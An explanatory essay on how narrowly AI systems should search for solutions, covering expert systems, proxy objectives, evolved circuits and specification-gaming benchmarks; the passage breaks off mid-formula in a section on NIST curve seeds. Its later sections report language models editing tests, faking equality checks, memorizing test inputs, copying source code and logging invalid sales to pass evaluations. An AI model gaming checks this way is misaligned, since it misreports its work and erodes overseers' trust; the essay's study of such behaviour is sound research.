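# Narrow or open: how widely an AI system should search for solutions, and what each choice costs in safety and usefulness

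## What can be restricted in an AI system, and why anyone would

Domain restriction means limiting what information an AI system has, what people may ask it, how it may answer, what it may do, or what it is scored on. Programmers have built restricted systems since the field began, at first because broader systems didn't work. Safety later became another reason, since a system with fewer options has fewer ways to cause harm. The alternative is an open-world system, which uses a broad model of the world and may consider options its user never listed. An open-world system is harder to predict, but a restricted one can miss the best solution to a person's problem because somebody left it outside the system's domain.

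An early case is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked about the patient's age and sex, the suspected organisms, the symptoms and the laboratory results, which the physician entered as single words or stock phrases, and then recommended a course of antibiotics. John McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) describes how MYCIN, told of a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera kills quickly through loss of fluid. The patient needs fluids first, and without them would most likely die long before the two weeks were up.

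MYCIN could not have recommended fluids for that purpose. McCarthy traced the failure to the program's ontology, the set of things it could hold information about, which included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. The program correctly answered a question that was roughly "what kills this organism?", but the physician wanted to keep the patient alive. This difference between the problem as written down and what the person wanted is a specification gap. The fluids are an out-of-scope solution because they serve the real aim but lie outside the specified problem.

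When used as intended, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practicing physicians, and about as well as specialists. McCarthy also granted that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhea. The experts he consulted disagreed about selling the program to doctors. Some had no objection as long as somebody kept its database current, while others thought it was nowhere near usable because it did not indicate the limits of its competence. Both views had merit, since MYCIN's narrowness did little damage while a person nearby supplied the missing knowledge, but the program could not check that such a person was there.

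### Five separate limits

At least five things about an AI system can be narrow or wide, though people call a system "narrow" as if that were a single property. The first is its knowledge, meaning the facts and training data that went into it. The second is the range of questions people may ask it. The third is the form of its answers, which can be tight (yes or no, a number, a legal move in a game) or as loose as an essay. The fourth is its actions, meaning whatever it can change without a person's help, such as moving money or running code. The fifth is its objective, meaning what the training or the search rewards.

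A chess program is narrow in all five respects. It contains the rules and perhaps a library of games, accepts only positions, returns only legal moves, changes only the board, and scores positions by the chance of winning.

A telephone company might put a general-purpose language model behind its billing page and instruct it to discuss only bills. The instruction narrows the questions the model is meant to answer but removes none of its knowledge, which is enormous because its training text covered law, medicine and much else. Its answers are still free text. The company can separately choose whether the model may only read accounts or also issue refunds up to some limit. A customer with an ordinary question might not be able to tell this chatbot from a hand-written billing program. The difference would appear with the first odd request, which the program couldn't answer but the chatbot might,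 saying far more than it should.

Two systems from Google DeepMind allow a closer comparison, because both searched for ways to multiply two matrices (grids of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. For 4×4 matrices, the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Any saving carries over to large matrices, because one can split them into blocks and apply the same method repeatedly.

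Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search into a game for a program named AlphaTensor. A three-dimensional table T of zeros and ones records which products of entries belong in which cell of the result. A multiplication recipe is a way of writing T as a sum of R simple pieces,

T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + u₂⊗v₂⊗w₂ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R,

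where each u, v and w is a list of numbers and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the next. Each piece costs one multiplication, so a smaller R means a faster recipe. AlphaTensor started from T, subtracted one piece per move, and lost a point for every move until it reached a table of zeros.

AlphaTensor is narrow in nearly every respect. It learned from its own games and from artificial examples, with no mathematical literature. Its objective was to keep the game short. Every number in u, v and w also had to come from a preset list, such as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Fawzi and colleagues used the list because they wanted exact recipes, and computers make rounding errors with arbitrary decimals. They acknowledged that this restriction could make the program miss efficient algorithms.

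For 4×4 matrices, AlphaTensor found a recipe with 47 multiplications, but it works only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, Strassen's 49 remained the record until AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a loop in which a language model rewrites the better programs from a pool of candidates and an evaluator, typically provided by the user, scores the results. The system draws on broad knowledge, but its objective is as narrow as AlphaTensor's. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had found a recipe with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers. According to *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026), Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic then obtained a 48-multiplication recipe that uses only fractions and whole numbers, and 48 remains the best known figure in that setting.

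The preset list may have kept AlphaTensor from finding this result. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive 4x4x4:48 algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a form of the 48-step recipe that works in any number system where one can divide by 2, and a list of whole numbers from −2 to 2 does not include one half. But the two systems differ in almost every part of their design, including their search method, so comparing them cannot show which restriction mattered. The comparison does show that a system can combine broad knowledge with a tightly defined objective, and that such a system can beat a specialist on the specialist's own problem.

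### Oracles, tools and agents

Some combinations of these limits have names. An oracle is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. A domain-limited oracle is competent in only one field, and a pocket calculator is a simple example. A tool AI works out and explains options but leaves the choice and the action to people. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the example of Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. An agent chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, as a self-driving car does when it picks a route and drives it.

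None of these names indicates how much a system knows about the world. A system's world model is its internal account of how things work, which it uses to predict what would happen. MYCIN's world model covered organisms and the drugs that kill them, and a route planner's covers roads and travel times. An oracle could in principle have a richer world model than any agent, and proposals such as Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI depend on separating understanding from action in this way.

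The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares four types of AI system far more capable than people: oracles; tools; genies, which carry out one command and wait for the next; and sovereigns, which pursue broad, long-range aims on their own. Bostrom argued that the types differ little in what they could ultimately bring about, since anyone can ask an oracle for step-by-step instructions and follow them, but that they need different precautions. People can confine an oracle to a narrow channel of communication. A genie is harder to confine, and a sovereign cannot be confined, so its safety depends on its goals. Bostrom still did not rank the oracle as simply the safest, because an oracle gives great power to whoever controls it, whereas designers could build a sovereign that favors nobody. He also doubted that a very powerful tool would remain just a tool, though Karnofsky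 and others disagreed. Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 15* summarizes part of this classification and rearranges the types along two scales, how far the system pursues goals and how far people oversee it. A reader's comment on the guide gives more modest examples, with search engines as oracles, industrial robots as genies, and automated trading systems as sovereigns.

### Closed worlds and open worlds

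Any system needs a way to treat what its world model leaves out. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) precisely describes two options from database theory, using an airline's records as the example. Suppose the records contain no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse. Under the closed-world assumption, a program treats whatever it cannot prove from its records as false, so it answers that the flight does not make that connection. Under the open-world assumption, a missing entry proves nothing, so the correct answer is that the program cannot tell.

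The closed reading is the sensible one for a timetable, because an airline with 500 flights and 100 cities would otherwise have to store nearly five million statements about which flights do not connect which cities. Reiter pointed out that this saving presumes total knowledge of the domain. An airline has that knowledge about its own flights, and Reiter thought most applications met the condition.

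The assumption can produce contradictions where knowledge has gaps. For example, a database might record that fog has cancelled either flight 203 or flight 205, but not which one. The program cannot prove that 203 is cancelled, so it treats 203 as running. It treats 205 as running for the same reason, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that this cannot happen if the database is consistent and each of its statements asserts at most one positive fact, which rules out "either this or that" entries.

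The closed-world assumption can mislead even when the logic is sound. If someone asks an airline's system for a direct flight to Toulouse and there isn't one, the system correctly answers "no". But someone who needs to be in Toulouse by Friday might do well to fly to Paris and take a train, and the system can't find that route because the airline's database has no trains in it.

Early AI programs operated in worlds where this difficulty could not arise. The best known is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. It took typed English instructions about colored blocks on a simulated table, moved the blocks and answered questions about what it had done. Winograd had supplied every object, every property and the effect of every move, so anything absent from the program's records was also absent from the table. SHRDLU reasoned in a version of PLANNER, a programming language in which,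 as Reiter points out, "not" means "not provable". This approach suited the blocks but not a kitchen or a hospital, where nobody can write down every relevant fact and the number of possible sequences of actions soon becomes too large to search.

McCarthy called the expert systems that followed "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond their intended scope and usually did not detect when a problem fell outside it. If a physician entered a bacterium that MYCIN had no record of, the program replied "unrecognized response", which was unhelpful but at least let the physician know to look elsewhere. Its failure with cholera was much worse, because it prescribed a treatment without any sign that the case was beyond its scope.

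### The trade-off, and who faces it

People had to expand SHRDLU's successors from a small domain by writing one fact at a time by hand. Current large language models instead start out with a wide range, and somebody has to decide whether to narrow it.

The case for narrowing is easiest to see in a domain small enough to search completely. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses the example of tic-tac-toe, where even a highly intelligent player can do no better than draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because that person can play perfectly too. Arbital adds that this holds only if the player can't affect anything outside the game. A computer player that could turn its own circuits into a radio, for example, could reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. Limiting the questions and answers therefore does little good if the system can get around the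 limit on its actions.

The cholera patient illustrates the case against narrowing. A restriction removes a whole group of options, both helpful and harmful, and whoever imposes it usually hasn't seen all of them. If they had, they could forbid the harmful ones individually and would hardly need the restriction.

Different people make this choice at different points. A developer picks the training data and the objective long before knowing most of the system's uses. A company that deploys someone else's model mostly controls which questions it may answer and which actions it may take. Our telephone company might reasonably forbid its chatbot to discuss anything but bills, but then a customer whose strange charges come from identity theft will get a careful explanation of the charges and no help with the theft.

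A researcher chooses how widely an AI system will search each time they write a problem down. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) is a study of people working with AlphaEvolve. The user describes the problem in ordinary language and supplies a simple first program, and the system then proposes and evaluates improvements. Although the specialists in the study knew their fields well, they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints in their own problems and the scoring that would guide the system toward valid solutions.

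## Stating the problem: what a specification leaves out

Nobody states a problem completely. Even the specialists using AlphaEvolve left constraints out of the problems they wrote down. A problem statement usually names some options and a measure of success. If it leaves out a good option, the system can't choose that option, and if the measure omits something people care about, the system may choose a plan that sacrifices it.

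### An ambulance service

Suppose the manager of a rural ambulance service wants fewer people to die before help arrives. All the ambulances start from one station, and the manager asks an AI system which of three routes out of town gives the lowest mean response time. The manager hasn't thought of two other plans: opening a second station, or declining calls from distant farms and making only the quick trips. The table gives invented figures for all five plans, counting lives saved relative to route A, the current route.

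| Plan | Mean response time | Lives saved per year | On the manager's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 14 minutes | 0 | Yes |
| Route B | 12 minutes | 4 | Yes |
| Route C | 11 minutes | 6 | Yes |
| Open a second station | 7 minutes | 14 | No |
| Decline distant calls | 6 minutes (answered calls only) | −20 | No |

A system that may only choose a route picks C, which saves six lives a year. If the manager instead lets the system consider anything that lowers the mean response time, it declines the distant calls, because doing so gives the lowest mean available, six minutes. The mean leaves out calls that no ambulance answers, so the service appears faster than ever while 20 more people die each year. Neither system picks the best plan, which is the second station.

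Response time is a proxy here, a measurable stand-in for what the manager wants. On the manager's own list, the faster of any two routes also saves more lives, so the manager could compare those routes for years without finding anything wrong with the proxy.

The example contains two separate losses. Write V(x) for the lives that plan x saves, R for the restricted set of plans (the routes), W for the wider set (all five), and x̂ for the plan in W that scores best on the proxy. Then

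loss from restriction = (best V in W) − (best V in R) = 14 − 6 = 8,

loss from the proxy over W = (best V in W) − V(x̂) = 14 − (−20) = 34.

Widening the domain removes the loss of 8 but exposes the service to the loss of 34, so with no other safeguard the manager is better off keeping the narrow question.

A reviewer can change that. Suppose somebody checks the system's proposal before anyone acts on it and rejects the plan to decline calls with probability p, after which the service chooses the second station. The expected number of lives saved is

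14p − 20(1 − p) = 34p − 20,

which exceeds the 6 from route C only if p is greater than 26/34, or about 0.76. A reviewer who catches the bad plan three times out of four isn't quite good enough.

When the proxy does no harm inside the restricted set, as here, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the two losses, 1 − 8/34, so it depends heavily on the stakes. If declining calls lost only 5 lives, the threshold would be about 0.58. If the second station saved 8 lives instead of 14, it would rise to about 0.93, because looking beyond the routes would gain little. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes the second station as a good plan. A reviewer who turned it down half the time, leaving the service with route C, would have to catch the bad plan about 87% of the time.

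The manager could forbid the system to decline calls, but would first have to anticipate that it might. A system with a wide enough domain might also reclassify slow calls as non-emergencies, or stop the clock when the ambulance enters the right street.

### Why omitted features get worse

The fastest plan was also the deadliest, and this may not have been bad luck. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an incomplete objective must eventually do harm.

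In the model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L). A person's utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited by a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, so once the resources are fully in use, nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. Each attribute i cannot fall below a floor bᵢ. The person gives the system a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L, and never revises it. The system then gradually changes the world to push the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

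Their first theorem is that if the process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. To see why, suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

In the ambulance service, the proxy leaves out the share of callers who get an ambulance. A trip to a distant farm ties up a crew that could have reached several people in town. The proxy rewards the system for using the crew in town, so the system can abandon farmers even if nothing in its objective singles them out.

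An attribute's floor may be tolerable, but the second theorem gives a condition under which the harm has no limit. The condition is that for every utility level u, however low, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. If the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that this guarantee fails without the condition.

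An example with two attributes shows how this happens. Let utility be x + y, and let the constraint be eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. Utility is highest at x = y = 0, where it equals 0. A system told to raise only x will push y to its floor, but x can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69. If the floor for y is −5, utility ends near −4.3. If the floor is −100, it ends near −99.3. The system keeps lowering y for almost no further gain in x. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that diminishing returns of this kind, together with some technical conditions, are enough for the theorem to apply.

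They also modeled a content recommendation service with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the proxy because both are hard to measure. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started. Because of the early rise, a company that evaluated the system in its first months would conclude that the proxy worked.

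The theorem assumes that the system optimizes almost without limit, that the attributes compete for the same resources, and that nobody corrects the proxy along the way. These are strong assumptions, and a route planner working for an afternoon meets none of them very well. But the theorem does explain why a proxy that has worked well under weak optimization offers little reassurance about strong optimization.

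Relaxing the assumptions leads to two remedies. In the first, the system holds every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the proxy also weighs the remaining attributes correctly, any gain on the proxy is a real gain. The manager's list of routes works roughly like this, because a choice of route can't change which calls get an answer. But it is generally hard to hold constant a large set of things that nobody has listed, and limits on side effects face the same difficulty.

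The other remedy is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this fails, because the system could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacts. The safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore added the assumption that the system lowers an omitted attribute only when it must do so to raise one in the proxy. The person can then put the attributes that currently matter most into the proxy, let the system make a small change, and choose again. Each step is an improvement as long as the system doesn't change the world faster than the person can respond.

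An objective can also reward too much, by giving a means some value of its own. Response time, for example, matters only because it helps to save lives. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes this kind of error. In its main example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward M but then keeps the system in an ordinary state for a very long time. If the proxy gives a reward of just M/20 for remaining at a useful intermediate stage, the system gets the highest average reward by staying there forever.

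Economists studied a version of this problem long before AI researchers did. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared objectives for AI systems with contracts, which usually don't specify what to do in every situation and perhaps never could. Contracts still work because people fill the gaps using laws and norms outside the document. If the ambulance manager hired a consultant to cut response times, the contract wouldn't need a clause against abandoning farmers, because the consultant would know that doing so was unacceptable and probably illegal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research into AI systems that could use the same laws and norms to fill gaps in their instructions.

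### Circuits that used unspecified physics

Experiments with electronic hardware show both what an unrestricted search can find and how it can go wrong. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate designs and repeatedly copies the better ones with random changes. Each design was a set of settings for 100 logic cells in one corner of a reconfigurable chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other.

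The circuit had no clock and no outside components for measuring time. Each cell reacted in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones the circuit had to tell apart, and many people thought the task impossible. A digital designer would have narrowed the search from the start by treating every cell as pure logic and forbidding connections that make cells behave otherwise. Thompson didn't restrict the search this way. He tested every candidate circuit on the real chip and scored it only on the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.

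After two to three weeks and about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. Only 32 cells contributed to the result. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected they influenced their neighbors through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, effects that the usual digital description of the chip leaves out.

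The score also left out temperature. The circuit worked across the ten-degree range the chip had been exposed to during the search, but its output began to flicker when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. The circuit also performed about 7% worse in another corner of the same chip, although another hundred generations of evolution produced one that worked perfectly there. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, which would add the omitted conditions to the specification without restricting the designs.

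*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a less welcome discovery, made while Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady wave, at 25 kHz using ten transistors and no capacitors. Random arrangements of transistors rarely oscillate, so he also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise, to give the search a starting point. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

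Some other circuits scored well by acting as radios, without oscillating stably. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and the transistors amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Those signals happened to stay steady for the two milliseconds each measurement lasted. Layzell had intended the circuit to generate the wave itself, but the score did not require it.

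The genuine oscillators also had strange dependencies. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, some circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as part of their wiring, and failed without it.

Running the search in a simulation would have prevented the radios, since experimenters simulate only what they think is relevant, and nobody would have included stray signals from office computers. But it would probably have prevented the successes as well. When the researchers simulated the evolved circuits, including all the stray capacitance they expected in the real hardware, the simulations did not oscillate. Bird and Layzell acknowledged that constraints make circuits easier to understand but give up any advantages an unconventional design might have.

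### Language models and impossible tests

The radios are a case of specification gaming, which *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines as an action that scores highly on the evaluation but that the system's developers or users did not intend. In 1998 a researcher reported that an evolutionary algorithm for landing aircraft had earned a perfect score by exploiting a bug in its simulator, where a large enough force overflowed the computer's number format and registered as zero. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects many such stories, which its organizers solicited on mailing lists in the field. We know from such collections that gaming happens, but we can't tell how often, because people don't submit their ordinary runs.

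*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models pass tests by violating the task description. It uses programming tasks from two collections, the algorithm puzzles of LiveCodeBench and the real software bugs of SWE-bench Verified. Each task has a description in words and a set of automatic tests, which the researchers altered to contradict the description. In one puzzle, for example, the correct count is 2 and the altered test requires 3. "One-off" versions change a single expected value, while "conflicting" versions add a second test that contradicts an existing one. An honest solution must fail, so any pass means that the model violated the description.

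The instructions clearly told the model to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to modify the tests. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed about half of the conflicting ones. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles, which involve a single file and, in the standard setup, no tools.

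Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. For example, when one test required a value to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 wrote a new type of object that counts as equal to any text. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Small changes in how the problem was stated had large effects. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction but 1% under a strict one, while the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, the strict instruction had less effect, reducing GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the model flag the task for human attention and stop worked better there, reducing GPT-5's rate to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Opus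 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but also made the models worse at the original, possible tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests preserved their performance on the original tasks and stopped them from editing the tests, but not from cheating in other ways.

These figures are somewhat noisy because some of the altered test files are broken (for example, some don't compile). *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, leaves out 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones for this reason.

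Newer models still cheat on these tasks. Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, measured a cheating rate of 29% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, counting runs that reached the message limit as honest. They then let the model keep notes while it did ten legitimate repair jobs, in which the program was correct and its test was out of date. With those notes loaded, its cheating rate rose to 74%, while Claude Fable 5 was barely affected. The notes often included a rule like "when a test disagrees, update the test". This rule was right for those ten jobs, but the notes left out the condition that made it right. An agent can therefore create a specification gap by writing itself a poor instruction, even if no person wrote one.

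The problem also occurs outside programming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings, five of which involve no code. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale, such as a colleague's. In another, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read, and one of them recommends replacing the assistant with a better product. All the models they tested, mostly from 2025, gamed the specification at least sometimes in a majority of the settings. Grok 4 did so most and Claude models least. In four pairs of open models, the version with more reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed more often than its predecessor, by between 32% and 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the idea that models learn to game specifications largely from the coding tasks in that training.

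Capability has a less consistent effect. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 projects, ranging from a small data parser to an entire operating system kernel. The agents could see tests for each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the description required. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones. This gap was smaller for stronger models and larger for bigger projects. In the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs instead of a working compiler.

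Zhao and colleagues count the entire gap as gaming, which is too broad because an honest programmer who failed to fit the parts together would also show a gap. This may also explain why stronger models look better on SpecBench and worse on ImpossibleBench. A stronger model is more likely to find the honest solution that a SpecBench project has, whereas extra skill can only help it cheat on a task that has no honest solution.

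Giving a system wider access gives it more ways to game a task. *ProgramBench* (2026) has models rebuild existing programs from scratch. When the models had internet access but were still told not to cheat, *ProgramBench* flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks. Nearly all of the flagged cheating was looking up the original source code. Nine AI judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks, so the true rate is uncertain.

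By mid-2026 gaming had made at least one important measurement unusable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate for that model ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the higher figure counts the cheating runs as successes. METR did not regard any of the figures as robust. But greater skill doesn't make cheating inevitable. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the UK AI Security Institute's conclusion that a model's training methods, including its alignment training, substantially shape how much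 it cheats.

### Tests that reject correct answers

The same kind of test can also be too strict. The tests in SWE-bench come from the change that fixed each bug, so they may require details of that fix that are missing from the task description. A model that fixes the bug differently then fails. Aggarwal (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two AI judges to look for such tests and flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in its successor, SWE-bench Pro. On tasks that human experts had already audited, the judges caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

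On average, the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks may just be harder, so Aggarwal relaxed the tests and reran 2,186 rejected solutions, and 61% passed. Like the second station, these were good answers that the person writing the specification had not thought of.

Using AI to write better tests doesn't yet solve the problem. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents turned plain-language descriptions into automatic checks, and none produced faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. Some checks raised false alarms because they required more than the description did, and others missed real violations. Loosening a check to admit unexpected solutions can let bad ones through, and tightening it can exclude good ones, so an overall error rate isn't enough to tell which change is needed.

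### Treating the objective as evidence

The approaches so far take the stated objective as fixed and try to optimize it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a system should instead treat the objective as evidence about what the designer wants. Its central assumption is that designers choose an objective because it produces good behavior in the situations they had in mind. The objective is therefore evidence of what they want in those situations, but says little about what they want in others.

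In the mathematical version, φ(ξ) lists the features of a path ξ, such as how many squares of grass it crosses, and the true reward is a weighted sum w\*·φ(ξ). The designer writes down proxy weights w̃ while thinking of a training environment M̃. The probability of choosing those weights is

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*·φ(ξ)]),

where the expectation is over the paths that a robot following w̃ would take in M̃. A designer is thus more likely to write down weights that lead to truly good behavior there, and the number β expresses how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w\*, starting from some prior.

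Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot crossing a grid toward a target. The designer prefers dirt to grass and has never thought about lava, which is absent from the training map but covers 5% of the test map. A robot that follows the stated reward literally may drive through the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot calculates that it would have behaved the same way on the training map whether or not the reward penalized lava, so the missing penalty is no evidence that lava is harmless. The robot then samples several plausible rewards, plans for the worst of them, and goes around the lava.

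The method also worked when the robot had no direct indicator for lava, only 50 raw measurements for each square. It did worse when the stated reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. In that case, the robot had to find a weighted sum of the raw measurements that matched behavior planned on the sorted map, and work out how uncertain that match was.

The ambulance manager's request for a low response time fits at least two aims, speed for its own sake and saving lives. Both aims favor route C among the three routes, so the request doesn't show which one the manager has. A system that considers both would not decline distant calls, since that would be terrible if the manager cared about lives.

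But the system might not propose the second station either. If it gives any weight to the possibility that the manager can't afford a building, planning for the worst case sends it back to route C. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as unfamiliar bad ones. Maximizing the average reward instead would not help much, because it amounts to planning with a single averaged objective and ignores how uncertain the system is. They suggested using the system's uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

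The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true objective, and weighted sums of a few features may not come close. It requires solving a planning problem many times, and it assumes a simple pattern of human error. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, still assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true objective and picks a proxy that approximately serves it in training. But an ambulance manager who has never weighed a distant farmer's life against three minutes for everyone in town may have no settled objective to recover.

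Inverse reward design also addresses only uncertainty about the aim. The strict instructions in ImpossibleBench explicitly required models to stop when a test contradicted the description, but GPT-5 still passed more than half of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Better inference about what people want won't help much if the system already has that information and pursues the score anyway.

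## Estimating what a narrow question will miss

A question limits a search by settling what counts as an answer. Programmers call one version of this the XY problem. A person wants X, decides that Y would achieve it, gets stuck on Y and asks only about Y. In a standard example, someone wants a file's extension, the part after the dot, but asks how to extract the last three characters of the file name. Code that does what they asked returns "pdf" for "report.pdf" but "peg" for "photo.jpeg".

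*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), a paper on how people could safely use an oracle AI, nevertheless recommends narrow questions, such as how to build a better bulldozer from given materials. The answer concerns one machine and a known stock of parts, so it leaves little room for a plan that affects the rest of the world. But a contractor who needs a hillside cleared might do better to rent an excavator, use explosives or move the road, and a question about bulldozers would miss these options. How much usefulness people lose by asking a narrow question depends on how likely the best answer is to lie outside it.

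### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

A question can exclude the right answer even when it seems to allow any method, as a puzzle in cryptography shows. Many secure internet connections rely on equations called elliptic curves. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of curves and published a "seed" for each, a 160-bit number. Anyone can put the seed through a hash function, which scrambles its input into a number that looks random, and derive one of the curve's coefficients from the result. This gave some assurance that nobody had picked the coefficient to create a weakness. But Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. In principle, the agency could have tried one seed after another until it got a curve that only it knew how to break.

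The best available account came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who reportedly generated the seeds. He recalled hashing a joke sentence, something like "Jerry deserves a raise", and then losing the exact wording along with an old computer. He tried every similar phrase he could think of, but none matched. He died in early 2023.

Later that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda organized a bounty of $12,288, or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity. *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* asked for the "pre-seeds", the inputs to the hash, and appealed to people who crack passwords. The rules allowed brute force, clever guessing, tracking down NSA employees or recovering an old backup. The announcement also covered many variations on the sentence, such as a missing period, a counter in decimal or binary, or repeated hashing, and warned that some details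 of the recollections might be wrong. But every variation assumed that somebody had hashed a sentence, and no amount of computing power would have found that sentence because it didn't exist.

In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude, which found the answer in under half an hour. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee did not mention the phrase theory. *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the employee asked how the numbers had been generated and gave no hints. It also reports that the model set the phrase theory aside from the start, which suggests the model knew the theory from its training data even though the employee had not mentioned it.

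Claude assumed that the original program had used an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s, and compared 34 combinations of such generators with the published values. One clue had been visible to anyone. Each seed splits into five blocks of 32 bits, and in four of the ten NIST seeds every block starts with a zero bit. In the usual hexadecimal notation, this means that each block's first digit is between 0 and 7. The seed for a curve called B-283 is an example:

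77E2B073 70EB0F83 2A6DD5B6 2DFC88CD 06BB84BE

A random seed has this property with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. The chance that at least four out of ten random seeds have it is

Σₖ C(10, k) · (1/32)ᵏ · (31/32)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 4 to 10,

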